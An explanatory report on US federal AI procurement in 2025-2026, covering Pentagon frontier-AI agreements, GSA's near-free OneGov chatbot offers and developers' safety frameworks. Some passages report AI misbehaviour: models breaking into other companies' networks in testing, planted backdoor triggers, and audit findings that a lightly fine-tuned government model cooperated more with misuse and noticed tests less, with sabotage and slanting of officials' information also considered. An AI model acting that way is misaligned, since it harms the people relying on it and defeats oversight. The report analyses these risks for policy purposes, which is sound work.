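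Khlaaf cited Grok as an example of a model steered by its own company. It had recently praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This danger is smaller if the company loses access to a model after delivery. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The finding doesn't extend to the other three companies, and lack of access would not protect against a trigger that someone had planted before delivery.

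The Pentagon official replied in writing that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping, follow security policies, and use "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to add anything, leaving it unclear whether CDAO had tested any of the models before the awards.

There is a good case for prototyping first. An agent's risks depend on what it does, what data it can see and who checks its work, and nobody had decided those things in the summer of 2025. A test of the bare model would have missed many of those risks. A $2 million trial can also save a great deal of money by showing early that an idea doesn't work. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, and according to Toh and Ayoub the partnership never produced an effective prototype.

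The Pentagon also cited speed as a reason. CDAO described its policy as "commercial-first" and products already on the market as the quickest route to wider use of AI. Hegseth went further in his January 2026 strategy, telling the department to treat moving too slowly as the greater risk (University of Oxford, 2026). The Oxford expert comment tied this policy to competition with China. Unlike the argument for prototyping first, the argument from speed supports not only testing later but also accepting less certainty about a system before using it.

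Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a CDAO predecessor, took a position between Khlaaf's and the department's. He was "all for" letting staff experiment, but he wanted the companies to share their internal test results and the government to run its own tests before staff used a model in operations. He thought the official had missed an easy opportunity by talking about "risk management" without mentioning test and evaluation.

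Shanahan also asked whether the companies had given the Pentagon their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. With the weights, government testers could run a model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and confirm that it hadn't changed since the last test. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It pointed instead to its own "rigorous safety testing", an international certificate for AI management and its rankings on public tests of security and honesty, none of which tests a military task. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions about the awards.

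Khlaaf's point about timing is a weak objection to signing an agreement, because agreeing to build something doesn't put it to use, but it is a much stronger objection to using a prototype that nobody has tested since the signing. The quoted text doesn't require a prototype to pass any test before troops rely on it, and the department itself decides when a prototype has succeeded and can go into production. Defense and intelligence agencies were also already using Claude when the prototyping began, so trial and use were not clearly separate even at the start.

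### Should the companies judge their own risks?

Khlaaf raised a separate objection in September 2026, when The Intercept published the risk-forecasting clause. She argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the dangers of its own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She called letting AI companies settle questions of risk with "life-or-death consequences" a "subversion of democratic processes".

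She also doubted that the companies were good at forecasting risks. In her view, their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A warning about an arms race, for instance, also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI. She cited recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models, working partly on their own, had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Companies that could not contain their own tests seemed to her a poor choice to help design safeguards for the military.

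The quoted clause gives the companies less power than this objection implies. Their role is advisory: they "can help DoD gain a better understanding" of risks, but the department is free to ignore a forecast or commission its own. An outside assessor would also struggle to predict the risks of an unreleased model without the company's help, since only the company has seen it. The break-ins show a failure of control, but Khlaaf could cite them only because the companies had disclosed them.

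Her objection applies more strongly to the conditions in which the Pentagon receives the advice. A department with a strong testing office can treat a supplier's forecast as one opinion and check it. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems and its assessment of the risk of harm to civilians. They also questioned whether it has access to the data needed to examine proprietary systems at all. With fewer testers and no access to the weights, officials may rely on the company's account because they have little else, even though no contract gives the company the final say.

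The Pentagon does not seem to have answered this objection publicly. Its replies to The Intercept that month were about the wording on refusals in a later OpenAI document. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their agreements. OpenAI said its tools support "legitimate national security work" and refuse uses that cross its published red lines, but it did not say who should check its forecasts.

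## What did the near-free offers give federal agencies?

In August and September 2025, GSA announced offers that let federal agencies use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok for between 42 cents and a dollar. Unlike the Pentagon agreements, the offers covered products already on sale and paid for no new development. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies for what they use, with a 50% discount from OpenAI and 40% from Anthropic. Google and xAI still charge less than a dollar.

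### How an agency buys through OneGov

Federal agencies have usually bought software separately, often through resellers, and have paid different prices for the same product. GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to change this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). GSA now negotiates directly with software makers. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's page for buyers, advertises discounts of 70% to 90% on ordinary software, so a price of a dollar was unusually low even for OneGov.

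Most OneGov deals use GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as a long-term contract with pre-approved suppliers. GSA approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for governmentwide contracts on 5 August 2025, a day before it announced OpenAI's $1 price, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. A company on the schedule earns money only when an agency places an order.

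An agency's own security officials must approve ChatGPT before the agency can order it. Its contracting staff then follow the schedule's ordering rules, which can include collecting quotes and recording why they chose a supplier. They place the order with Carahsoft, a Virginia reseller, using a special product code for the $1 deal. An agency can also authorize one of its contractors to order at the OneGov price. Anthropic's offer included Congress and the courts, but they had to order Claude through their own contracts.

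GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI) advises agencies to define the problem they want to solve and start with a small group of users, but a flat price of a dollar gave them little financial reason to limit the number of users at first.

### The four offers compared

| Company | Product | Price | Who could buy | Start | End | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
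| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Federal agencies | 14 August 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 60 days of unlimited advanced models; training |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | August 2025 | 10 August 2026, later 31 October 2026 | Technical support |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | 21 August 2025 | 2026, later 28 February 2027 | Research tools, image and video generation, AI agents; cloud discounts |
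| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | Federal agencies | 25 September 2025 | March 2027 | Help from xAI engineers; training |

GSA's announcement confirms the 47-cent price for Gemini. ChatGPT and Claude probably cost $1 each per agency, although GSA's OneGov page listed ChatGPT at $1 per user and some news reports describe Claude's price the same way. GSA announced the Claude offer as $1 per agency, and a GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that a dollar would cover all of an agency's ChatGPT users, whether there were 1,000 or 5,000.

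OpenAI's offer ended on 30 September 2026 "no matter the customer's start date", according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. An agency that ordered in June 2026 therefore got less than four months for its dollar. OpenAI said the offer was for the executive branch, while Carahsoft defines eligible buyers to include any federal government body.

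GSA first said that Google's offer was valid through 2026, but Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* gave the end date as 30 September. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google then extended the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027.

The terms were also narrower than the announcements suggested. GSA promised agencies Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates", but Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the purchase guide for Claude, limits the $1 deal to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only", which excluded Opus, Anthropic's most capable line when the offer began. The guide also restricts the executive-branch part of the offer to civilian agencies, so the Pentagon could not have used it to get Claude for $1.

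### What a 10,000-person agency would have paid

Before the OneGov offer, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise on the GSA schedule for $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner. At that price, an agency would have paid $1.91 million a year to cover 10,000 employees, compared with $1 under OneGov.

Few agencies would have bought a subscription for everyone at the old price, though. If this one would otherwise have bought 1,000, the offer saved it at most the $191,000 they would have cost. The other 9,000 employees got a tool that the agency had not been willing to pay for, which may well have been useful to them but didn't reduce the agency's spending.

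GSA's published savings may exceed what agencies would otherwise have spent. GSA (2026) credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, or about two years of ChatGPT at $191 a year. Agencies are unlikely to have planned to spend that much on chatbots for their whole staff. GSA probably compared the offers with the normal price of a subscription for everyone who gained access, although the announcement does not include the calculation.

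The $1 price also did not cover everything. After the first 60 days, an agency that wanted more use of OpenAI's advanced models could buy packs of credits. Carahsoft also sold training and support packages for agencies with 1,000 to 50,000 users. These extras could have left the 10,000-person agency with a substantial bill, but it could also have declined them and kept the basic product.

### Data, security and acceptable use

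OpenAI made the clearest public promise about data. Its *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) says that the company does not train its models on business customers' inputs or outputs and that the same safeguards would apply to federal agencies. Carahsoft's guide adds that agencies' data would stay in the United States. The Claude guide also rules out training on customers' data, but only in its description of Claude for Enterprise. GSA's announcements for Google and xAI contain no such promise, although either company may have made one in unpublished terms.

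The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets the security of cloud products centrally, so agencies don't each have to do it from scratch. Its High level is for the most sensitive unclassified data, such as law enforcement records. Claude for Government supported work at that level, and Google's cloud products were authorized for it. When GSA put the companies on its schedule, FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still pursuing accreditation and meanwhile offered their technology through platforms such as Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Carahsoft's later guide describes ChatGPT as FedRAMP-authorized.

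Grok's security standing was weaker. GSA said agencies would have "an upgrade path" to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels. A product can align with a standard without having passed the review, and the word "upgrade" suggests that the 42-cent version was not even aligned. GSA advises buyers that cloud suppliers must have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. An agency's security staff would have needed to settle Grok's authorization status with xAI before letting employees put government data into it.

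Neither the announcements nor the purchase guides list the uses the companies prohibited. Under OneGov, GSA generally adopts suppliers' commercial terms wherever possible, so the companies' ordinary usage policies probably applied. An agency that wanted to use Claude to sift through Americans' social media posts, for example, would have had to look up Anthropic's rules on surveillance.

No public document about the four offers mentions a safety framework. The closest references are OpenAI's mention of "strong guardrails" and GSA's statement that the xAI deal supported "responsible AI innovation". The developers may still have applied their frameworks to these models, since agencies were getting much the same products as businesses. But the published terms gave agencies no right to see a model's safety tests, or to be told, before employees started using a new version, that it had crossed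 a threshold. This information would have been especially relevant to Grok. Bloomberg Government reported that Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning groups had argued that inaccuracies, hate speech and ideological bias made the chatbot unsafe for federal use.

### Could agencies leave after the trial?

Within days, Ask Sage, a company that helps organizations use AI models from different suppliers, made the first formal objection. It challenged the OpenAI and Anthropic deals at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which also hears complaints about federal contracts. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, claimed that the deals broke federal rules on security, pricing and competition and would lock agencies in, according to *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025). Ask Sage had an obvious commercial interest, since it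 is hard to sell access to AI models when their makers offer it for almost nothing.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues in a March 2026 paper that the deals may not create much technical lock-in, where an agency can't move its data or software to another product. She is more worried about habit. Employees build up projects in one chatbot and managers design procedures around it, so by the time the agency has to pay the real price, it would have to undo months of work to leave. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman said she would "weep" if she had to delete her Claude account.

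She concluded that agencies should secure good long-term terms during the trial, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She also pointed out that federal purchasing rules already warn against suppliers that charge less than cost to win a customer. If an agency withdraws the tools, employees may turn to products it has not approved. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals said they already used such products.

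GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or causes lock-in. It says that agencies remain free to choose other products, that it makes the agreements through competitive processes, and that suppliers still compete for individual orders. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, has added that the government has less bargaining power when agencies buy separately. She described the near-free deals as a way for agencies to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

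This deals more with agencies' legal freedom to switch, which Tillipman doesn't dispute, than with employees' habits. In September 2025, according to MeriTalk, GSA officials said they were trying to lengthen short deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure". (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is the company that makes a product.) A longer trial postpones the bill, but it also gives employees more time to become dependent on the product.

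Competition for individual orders is also a limited check, because federal rules generally let agencies place very small orders without comparing suppliers, and a one-dollar order qualifies. An agency could therefore adopt a chatbot for its entire workforce with less scrutiny than it might give to a routine purchase such as office chairs.

The low prices made it cheap for agencies to use several suppliers at once. All four products together cost an agency $2.89, and staff who use both Claude and Gemini will find it easier to give up either one. Perplexity, a smaller company with an AI search product, joined OneGov at 25 cents. Some rivals could therefore still join, but they had to match a price close to zero, which is much easier for a company with wealthy investors.

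### How many agencies took part

In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making the products available to about 3.4 million people. GSA has not said how many agencies placed those orders. One agency may have ordered several products, so the number of agencies could be well below 120.

The figure for people counts everyone the tools are available to, whether or not they use them. It exceeds the civilian federal workforce, which is under three million, so GSA must have included military personnel or counted some people more than once. OpenAI reported more than a million users by August 2026, but that total includes users in state and local governments.

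Smeltzer also gave some evidence against the lock-in argument. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), she said that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. Those contracts may not have been cheap, and she acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase".

### Anthropic's removal and return

GSA removed Claude from its civilian offers in 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow "any lawful use". In May 2026, the OneGov page listed OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity but not Anthropic, whose $1 offer was supposed to run until August.

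Claude was back by mid-August, when FedScoop counted it among three popular deals due to expire in September and Carahsoft listed 30 September as the end of access. The California court's ruling for Anthropic on 27 August came too late to explain its return, but an earlier order in the same case might explain it.

In September Anthropic extended the $1 price to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon eight days after Will's report, but the ruling did not stop civilian purchases. On 27 October GSA announced a larger agreement with Anthropic, and on 25 November GSA's price list showed Claude as available to all federal agencies until January 2029.

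The removal does not seem to have done lasting damage to Anthropic's civilian business. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude and that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February. Anthropic does not give the February number, which may have been small.

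An agency office that had reorganized its work around Claude in the autumn of 2025 could have lost its supplier the next spring because of a dispute over military use that didn't involve the office. Agencies therefore have a good reason to keep a second product in use, even if the first is nearly free.

### GSA's proposed clause on AI use

During 2026 GSA also drafted a standard contract clause that could have settled the question of acceptable use for civilian agencies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first draft to January. A second followed on 6 March, eight days after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, and GSA indicated it would add this version to all new and existing schedule contracts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

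The draft would have required AI companies to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for "any lawful" purpose, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. It would also have overridden any conflicting supplier policy, according to Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog. Together, these provisions would have let a civilian agency ignore a developer's usage policy as long as it stayed within the law. For instance, a company that banned surveillance of Americans could not have enforced the ban against an agency with legal authority for such surveillance.

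The same draft would have given the government some protections that the 2025 offers did not mention. Suppliers would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours. The government could have tested their systems for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, without revealing its methods, and could have ended a contract if a system failed to meet the "Unbiased AI Principles". The government's tests would have had no connection to the thresholds in a developer's safety framework.

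GSA published a revised version as a formal proposal on 17 June. It applies only to contractors that use large language models to process government data, but it gives them more detailed duties, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, saying that a company that runs other developers' models on its platform can't answer for their behavior. Nvidia objected that the rule could exclude models that anyone can download, because their publishers may have no contact with the government and no way to comply.

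The clause was still a proposal at that point, but GSA can put terms into an agreement without a finished regulation if the supplier is willing to sign. Its agreement with OpenAI, announced in September, incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions to help safeguard government data". The announcement does not reproduce those terms. They may cover only data protection, as the description suggests, or also include some version of the licence for any lawful use.

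### What replaced the $1 deals

The OpenAI agreement, announced on 10 September 2026, was the first successor to the near-free offers. It runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028 and gives agencies 50% off the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, with no minimum order. OpenAI also waived a fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

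For the 10,000-person agency, the cost now depends on how much its employees use ChatGPT. At half price, the old rate of $191 per employee per year buys tokens worth $382 at full price, or about $32 a month. If the average employee uses less than that, the agency pays less than subscriptions for everyone would have cost before OneGov. If average use is $10 a month at full price, the agency's annual bill is $600,000. That is less than a third of the old price for the whole workforce, but still a large increase for an agency that paid $1 the year before.

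The bill is also harder to predict. According to Wilkinson, the research firm Gartner says suppliers are not open about how they count and charge for tokens, and an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check their consumption regularly.

Anthropic's new agreement has the same structure, with a 40% discount and no minimum. The company estimates that the agreement will save the government $1 billion, but the savings depend on how much agencies buy.

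So far, Tillipman's prediction has been only partly right. As she expected, agencies that want to keep ChatGPT or Claude have to pay far more than a dollar. But the government had enough bargaining power to get half off without committing to buy anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's summary of the deal also lists most-favored pricing, which normally means a supplier can't offer comparable customers a better price. That term alone wouldn't stop OpenAI from raising its prices for everyone, which would make the 50% discount worth less.

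Competition probably helped, because OpenAI had to negotiate while Google was still selling Gemini for 47 cents, and an agency that didn't want to pay for ChatGPT could move its staff to Gemini. If many agencies stay with ChatGPT even as their bills climb, that will suggest that habit matters more than price, although some may stay because they think it is the better product. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the agreement includes a progress check after one year, so GSA should have some evidence by late 2027.

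Google's customers may face the decision sooner. The 47-cent price expires on 28 February 2027, and according to Carahsoft's Gemini page, quoted by FedScoop in August 2026, customers "must renew at a per user price" when the promotion ends.

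## Did the developers tie the awards to their safety frameworks?

None of the four companies named its safety framework when it announced its Pentagon award, and the published passages of the contracts don't mention one either. Only Anthropic seems to have reported publicly on the safety of a model it supplies to national security customers. Anthropic published that report in February 2026, seven months after the award, and disclosed in it that Claude runs on classified networks without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

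Three of the companies had a framework in force in July 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. xAI had published only a draft, which it finished in August.

| Company | Rules named in the award announcement | Framework's terms on government or military use, July 2025 | Reference to the framework in released contract text | Later safety report on the model supplied |
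|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policies | No military rule; covers customers and "trusted users" | None found | Claude Gov, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Usage policies | No military rule; covers new and changed deployments | None found | None found |
| Google | Neither | No military rule; final review comes before general release | None found | None found for a military version |
| xAI | Neither | Draft only; allowed for fuller access by government agencies | None found | None found |

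Something marked "none found" may still exist, because the government redacted much of the contract text and a company can test a model without publishing the results.

### What the companies announced

Anthropic came closest to mentioning its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its announcement, it credited "rigorous safety testing, collaborative governance development, and strict usage policies" with making Claude suitable for sensitive national security work. The testing presumably included whatever the policy required, but the announcement did not mention the policy or that it might limit what Anthropic could deliver.

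OpenAI named only its usage policies. Its earlier post introducing ChatGPT Gov, a version of the chatbot that agencies run in their own cloud accounts, sets the same condition. When Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, used the word "framework" in a statement that Breaking Defense (2025) carried, she was describing CDAO's effort to work out how to use OpenAI's expertise to develop and test other tools for the department.

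Neither Google nor xAI named any rules. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract to accelerate AI and cloud*, promised "secure, scalable, and responsible AI solutions". xAI wrote nothing about safety, although Grok had praised Hitler days earlier (AFP, *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot*, 2025). A safety framework would not have helped much with that failure, which did not depend on advanced capabilities.

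The Pentagon didn't mention the frameworks either. CDAO (2025) praised frontier AI companies for pioneering work on the technology's "benefits and risks", but did not say it had read their policies or would hold the companies to them.

OpenAI's press release named its usage policies but not its safety framework, probably because the company expected more questions about how soldiers would use its models than about the models' capabilities. The press release is weak evidence of what OpenAI does in practice.

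### What the frameworks covered in July 2025

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that May has no rule specifically for military customers, but its general terms are broad enough to include them. Its deployment standards are meant to ensure safe use by "external users (i.e., our users and customers)", a group that includes the Pentagon.

The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft. A model needs ASL-3 if Anthropic can't show that it is safely below a threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need these protections in May 2025, two months before the award.

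Several of the ASL-3 and governance terms bear directly on a government sale:

- Anthropic may give "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards if it shows that other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Those could include vetting users, monitoring, keeping logs and planning for incidents.
- If a model runs in a partner's computing environment, Anthropic must document how it will still meet the standard there.
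- An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.
- Anthropic publishes summaries of its safety evaluations when it deploys a model. A footnote adds that if it makes only a "limited" deployment, it will probably give the details to a U.S. government body instead.

So Anthropic had promised, before anyone at the Pentagon asked, to check this kind of contract against its framework. It is not public whether the officer reviewed the 2025 agreement or what any review found. Under the footnote, Anthropic could also take a model built only for the Pentagon through the whole process without any public report and still keep its promise.

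The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold for which OpenAI has not already set up safeguards. It gives fine-tuning access as an example of a change that can make an earlier review out of date. A custom model for the Pentagon could therefore need its own review, but only if OpenAI thought the customization or the setting had created a new risk. The framework also lets OpenAI argue that a deployment is safe partly because of who has access to it, which is similar to Anthropic's provision for trusted users.

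Google DeepMind's framework was less clear on whether a Pentagon-only version of a model needed a safety review. The February 2025 text required a corporate body to approve the safety case for a model that had reached a "critical capability level" before the model's general release. A version that only the Pentagon can use is not generally available in the ordinary sense, so the text did not plainly require a review, though Google may well apply the same one to restricted versions.

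xAI's draft, also from February 2025, was limited to future models that the company was not yet developing. It is unclear whether that included Grok 4, which xAI promoted in its award announcement. The draft did mention government agencies, as possible members of a small group that might get a model's full abilities while the public got a restricted version. xAI kept this idea in the final framework of August 2025. But in July, CDAO made its agreement with a company that had no finished safety framework to tie it to.

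The frameworks also differed in which abilities they treated as dangerous. OpenAI and Google had thresholds for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold for it. This mattered for defense work because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Anthropic was planning in October 2025 to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations. Under Anthropic's rules, the usage policy determined whether this was allowed, because no level of hacking ability would automatically have triggered new safeguards.

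### What the contract papers contain

The clause on risk-forecasting exercises is the closest thing to a safety framework in the quoted contract text, and it sets no thresholds. The Intercept reports no reference to the companies' own frameworks. Since the outlet was looking for terms on safety and oversight, this is some evidence that the contracts don't contain one, but it could not read the passages the government had redacted.

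Two redacted passages in OpenAI's papers might refer to its safety framework. The amendment of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government withheld in full. It could describe how OpenAI checks the model for dangerous abilities, how military officers supervise its use, or something else. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network versions of those companies' agreements, so they can't yet be fairly compared with OpenAI's.

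The same amendment lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" as something OpenAI must deliver, again with the description redacted. An earlier, less redacted document obtained by The Intercept defines Mission Models as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that document was a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company.

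Whatever the final definition, the heading suggests that OpenAI was to supply custom models and test them, but it doesn't specify what the tests were for. The draft mentions "national security problem sets", which sounds like a measure of usefulness. If a Mission Model sorted 95 out of 100 intercepted messages correctly, for example, the Pentagon could use that score to decide whether to buy it, but not to judge whether the model would also explain how to culture a pathogen.

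A reference to the developer's framework in the contract would make a practical difference. Suppose that six months after a company delivers a model, better tests show that the model is over a threshold, and the framework requires new filters. The Pentagon objects that the filters block legitimate work and that the contract doesn't provide for them. If the contract incorporates the framework, the company can add the filters without breaking the agreement. Otherwise, it may have to choose between its promise to the public and its obligations to the Pentagon.

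Citing a safety framework in a contract would also benefit the government, because the frameworks are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own whenever it likes. By writing a particular version into the contract, the Pentagon could have held the company to it.

### What Anthropic reported about Claude Gov

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the best public evidence that any of the companies applied its framework to a model for national security customers. Anthropic published it under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires regular reports on catastrophic risks from the company's models. The main Claude Gov model at the time was a version of the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been "lightly fine-tuned to reduce refusals in classified government settings".

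Anthropic said it had not previously published alignment results for this version, meaning tests of whether a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. It ran only an automated audit, in which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that rarely refuses anything probed Claude Gov for bad behavior. The results were mixed:

- Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse.
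- In some cases it also cooperated in areas where Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals.
- Measures of deception and sabotage showed little or no change.
- The model was less likely than the original Sonnet 4.5 to remark that it might be in a test.

Anthropic concluded that it had no specific reason to worry about sabotage by Claude Gov. It acknowledged that the unintended cooperation might matter for misuse by people, but this part of the report was about models acting against their users. Some of the detail is redacted to protect intellectual property.

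The unintended cooperation is the most useful finding for judging the other companies' military models. A developer might train a model to stop refusing questions about enemy missile sites and find that it is also more willing to help with fraud. The safety report on the commercial model would not show this, because the change came later. Anthropic warns that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's alignment.

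The report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons covers the filters, which Anthropic calls classifier guards. These are separate AI systems that read what a user asks and what Claude answers, and block dangerous material as it appears. They are a central part of ASL-3. Sonnet 4.5 has ASL-3 protections, and under the report's rules a derivative gets the same designation as its parent, so Claude Gov is an ASL-3 model too.

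Yet Anthropic does not require the filters for Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret networks, where it relies on the government's controls instead. Users need a security clearance and access to an isolated network, which they can reach only from approved locations. Anthropic said it would serve Claude this way to as many authorized users as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people hold such clearances. The other large exemption, for a life sciences company, covers up to 10,000 users, and the remaining exemptions cover a few hundred people in total.

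The obvious reason for the exemption is that an analyst trying to work out whether a foreign laboratory is making a weapon has to ask the sort of question the filters are meant to block.

This reporting is limited evidence about the 2025 agreement. Anthropic already offered Claude Gov before the award, and the prototypes it promised CDAO may be different models. The exemption covers Secret and Top Secret networks, while the prototypes probably ran on unclassified ones. The report shows that Anthropic counted a national security model under its framework, but not that it assessed every model it built for the Pentagon.

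### Can Anthropic see enough to report on government use?

Anthropic ranked governments as the second most important setting for sabotage risk, after AI companies. It said a model helping to prepare information for senior officials could slant what they see. It judged this unlikely, mainly because its tests found no sign that Claude had goals that would lead it to do this, and partly because governments are usually slow to adopt new technology.

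Anthropic was less confident about backdoors, the kind of planted trigger Khlaaf had warned about. It had seen no successful attack of this type, but it admitted that its "limited visibility into government use" made it harder to test Claude under conditions realistic enough to catch one.

The report also lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on an AI model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Another is the release of a new model into a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful insight into how it behaves.

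Anthropic would have trouble noticing either one on a classified network, because it has no access to Claude there. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, a month after the report, that U.S. Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know.

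Officers may have checked every suggestion Claude made, so using it to help identify targets does not necessarily amount to heavy reliance. But Anthropic had based its risk assessment partly on how heavily the government relied on Claude, which it could learn only from the government or the press.

### What the other companies reported

No comparable report is known for an OpenAI Mission Model or for the specialized versions of ChatGPT and Grok that the Pentagon added to its internal portal in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT Mil covers data protection: the tool keeps the department's data within its own environment, OpenAI doesn't train on it, and staff can use the tool for sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon also calls the tool "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean a different model or only different menus and security settings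 around the ordinary one.

The gap may be smaller for Google. Google Cloud offered Gemini for Government to three million civilian and military staff for routine work such as summarizing policy handbooks and drafting emails. If this is the commercial Gemini model in a more secure environment, Google's published reports on Gemini already cover most of what matters. If Google also built models for the 2025 agreement, those reports would cover them less fully.

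Light fine-tuning adds little knowledge of biology or hacking, so a report on the commercial model is a good guide to a military version's knowledge, but not to which requests it will carry out. OpenAI, Google and xAI could each have tested this privately, and the Pentagon may have seen the results.

### A model over the threshold

The frameworks are easier to compare by following one model through them. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in the autumn of 2025 and can't rule out that it would help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Anthropic releases the model to the public with ASL-3 protections. The company then trains a second version that refuses fewer requests from military analysts and delivers it to a classified network.

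Something close to this happened with Sonnet 4.5. It scored 0.89 on a set of virology tasks that tested whether a model could complete the steps needed to acquire a pathogen, above the 0.8 level at which Anthropic considers ASL-3.

Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic would have had these duties:

1. Protect the model's weights from theft by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, and document how this would work on the customer's network.
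2. Keep the usual safeguards against misuse, or show that other controls gave equivalent assurance for these particular users.
3. Have the Responsible Scaling Officer review the contract, if it counted as a major one.
4. Tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" that the model needed more than baseline protection.

The policy did not clearly require new tests of the military version. Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. A light round of training to reduce refusals would fall far below that threshold. The officer could choose to order an assessment anyway.

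The policy also did not explain how to judge whether two sets of controls are equivalent. For Claude Gov, the argument for relying on clearances is fairly strong. The threshold mainly concerns amateurs who could not make a weapon without help, and very few of them can get into a Top Secret facility. An isolated network also keeps out anonymous users who try thousands of tricks until one gets past the model's training.

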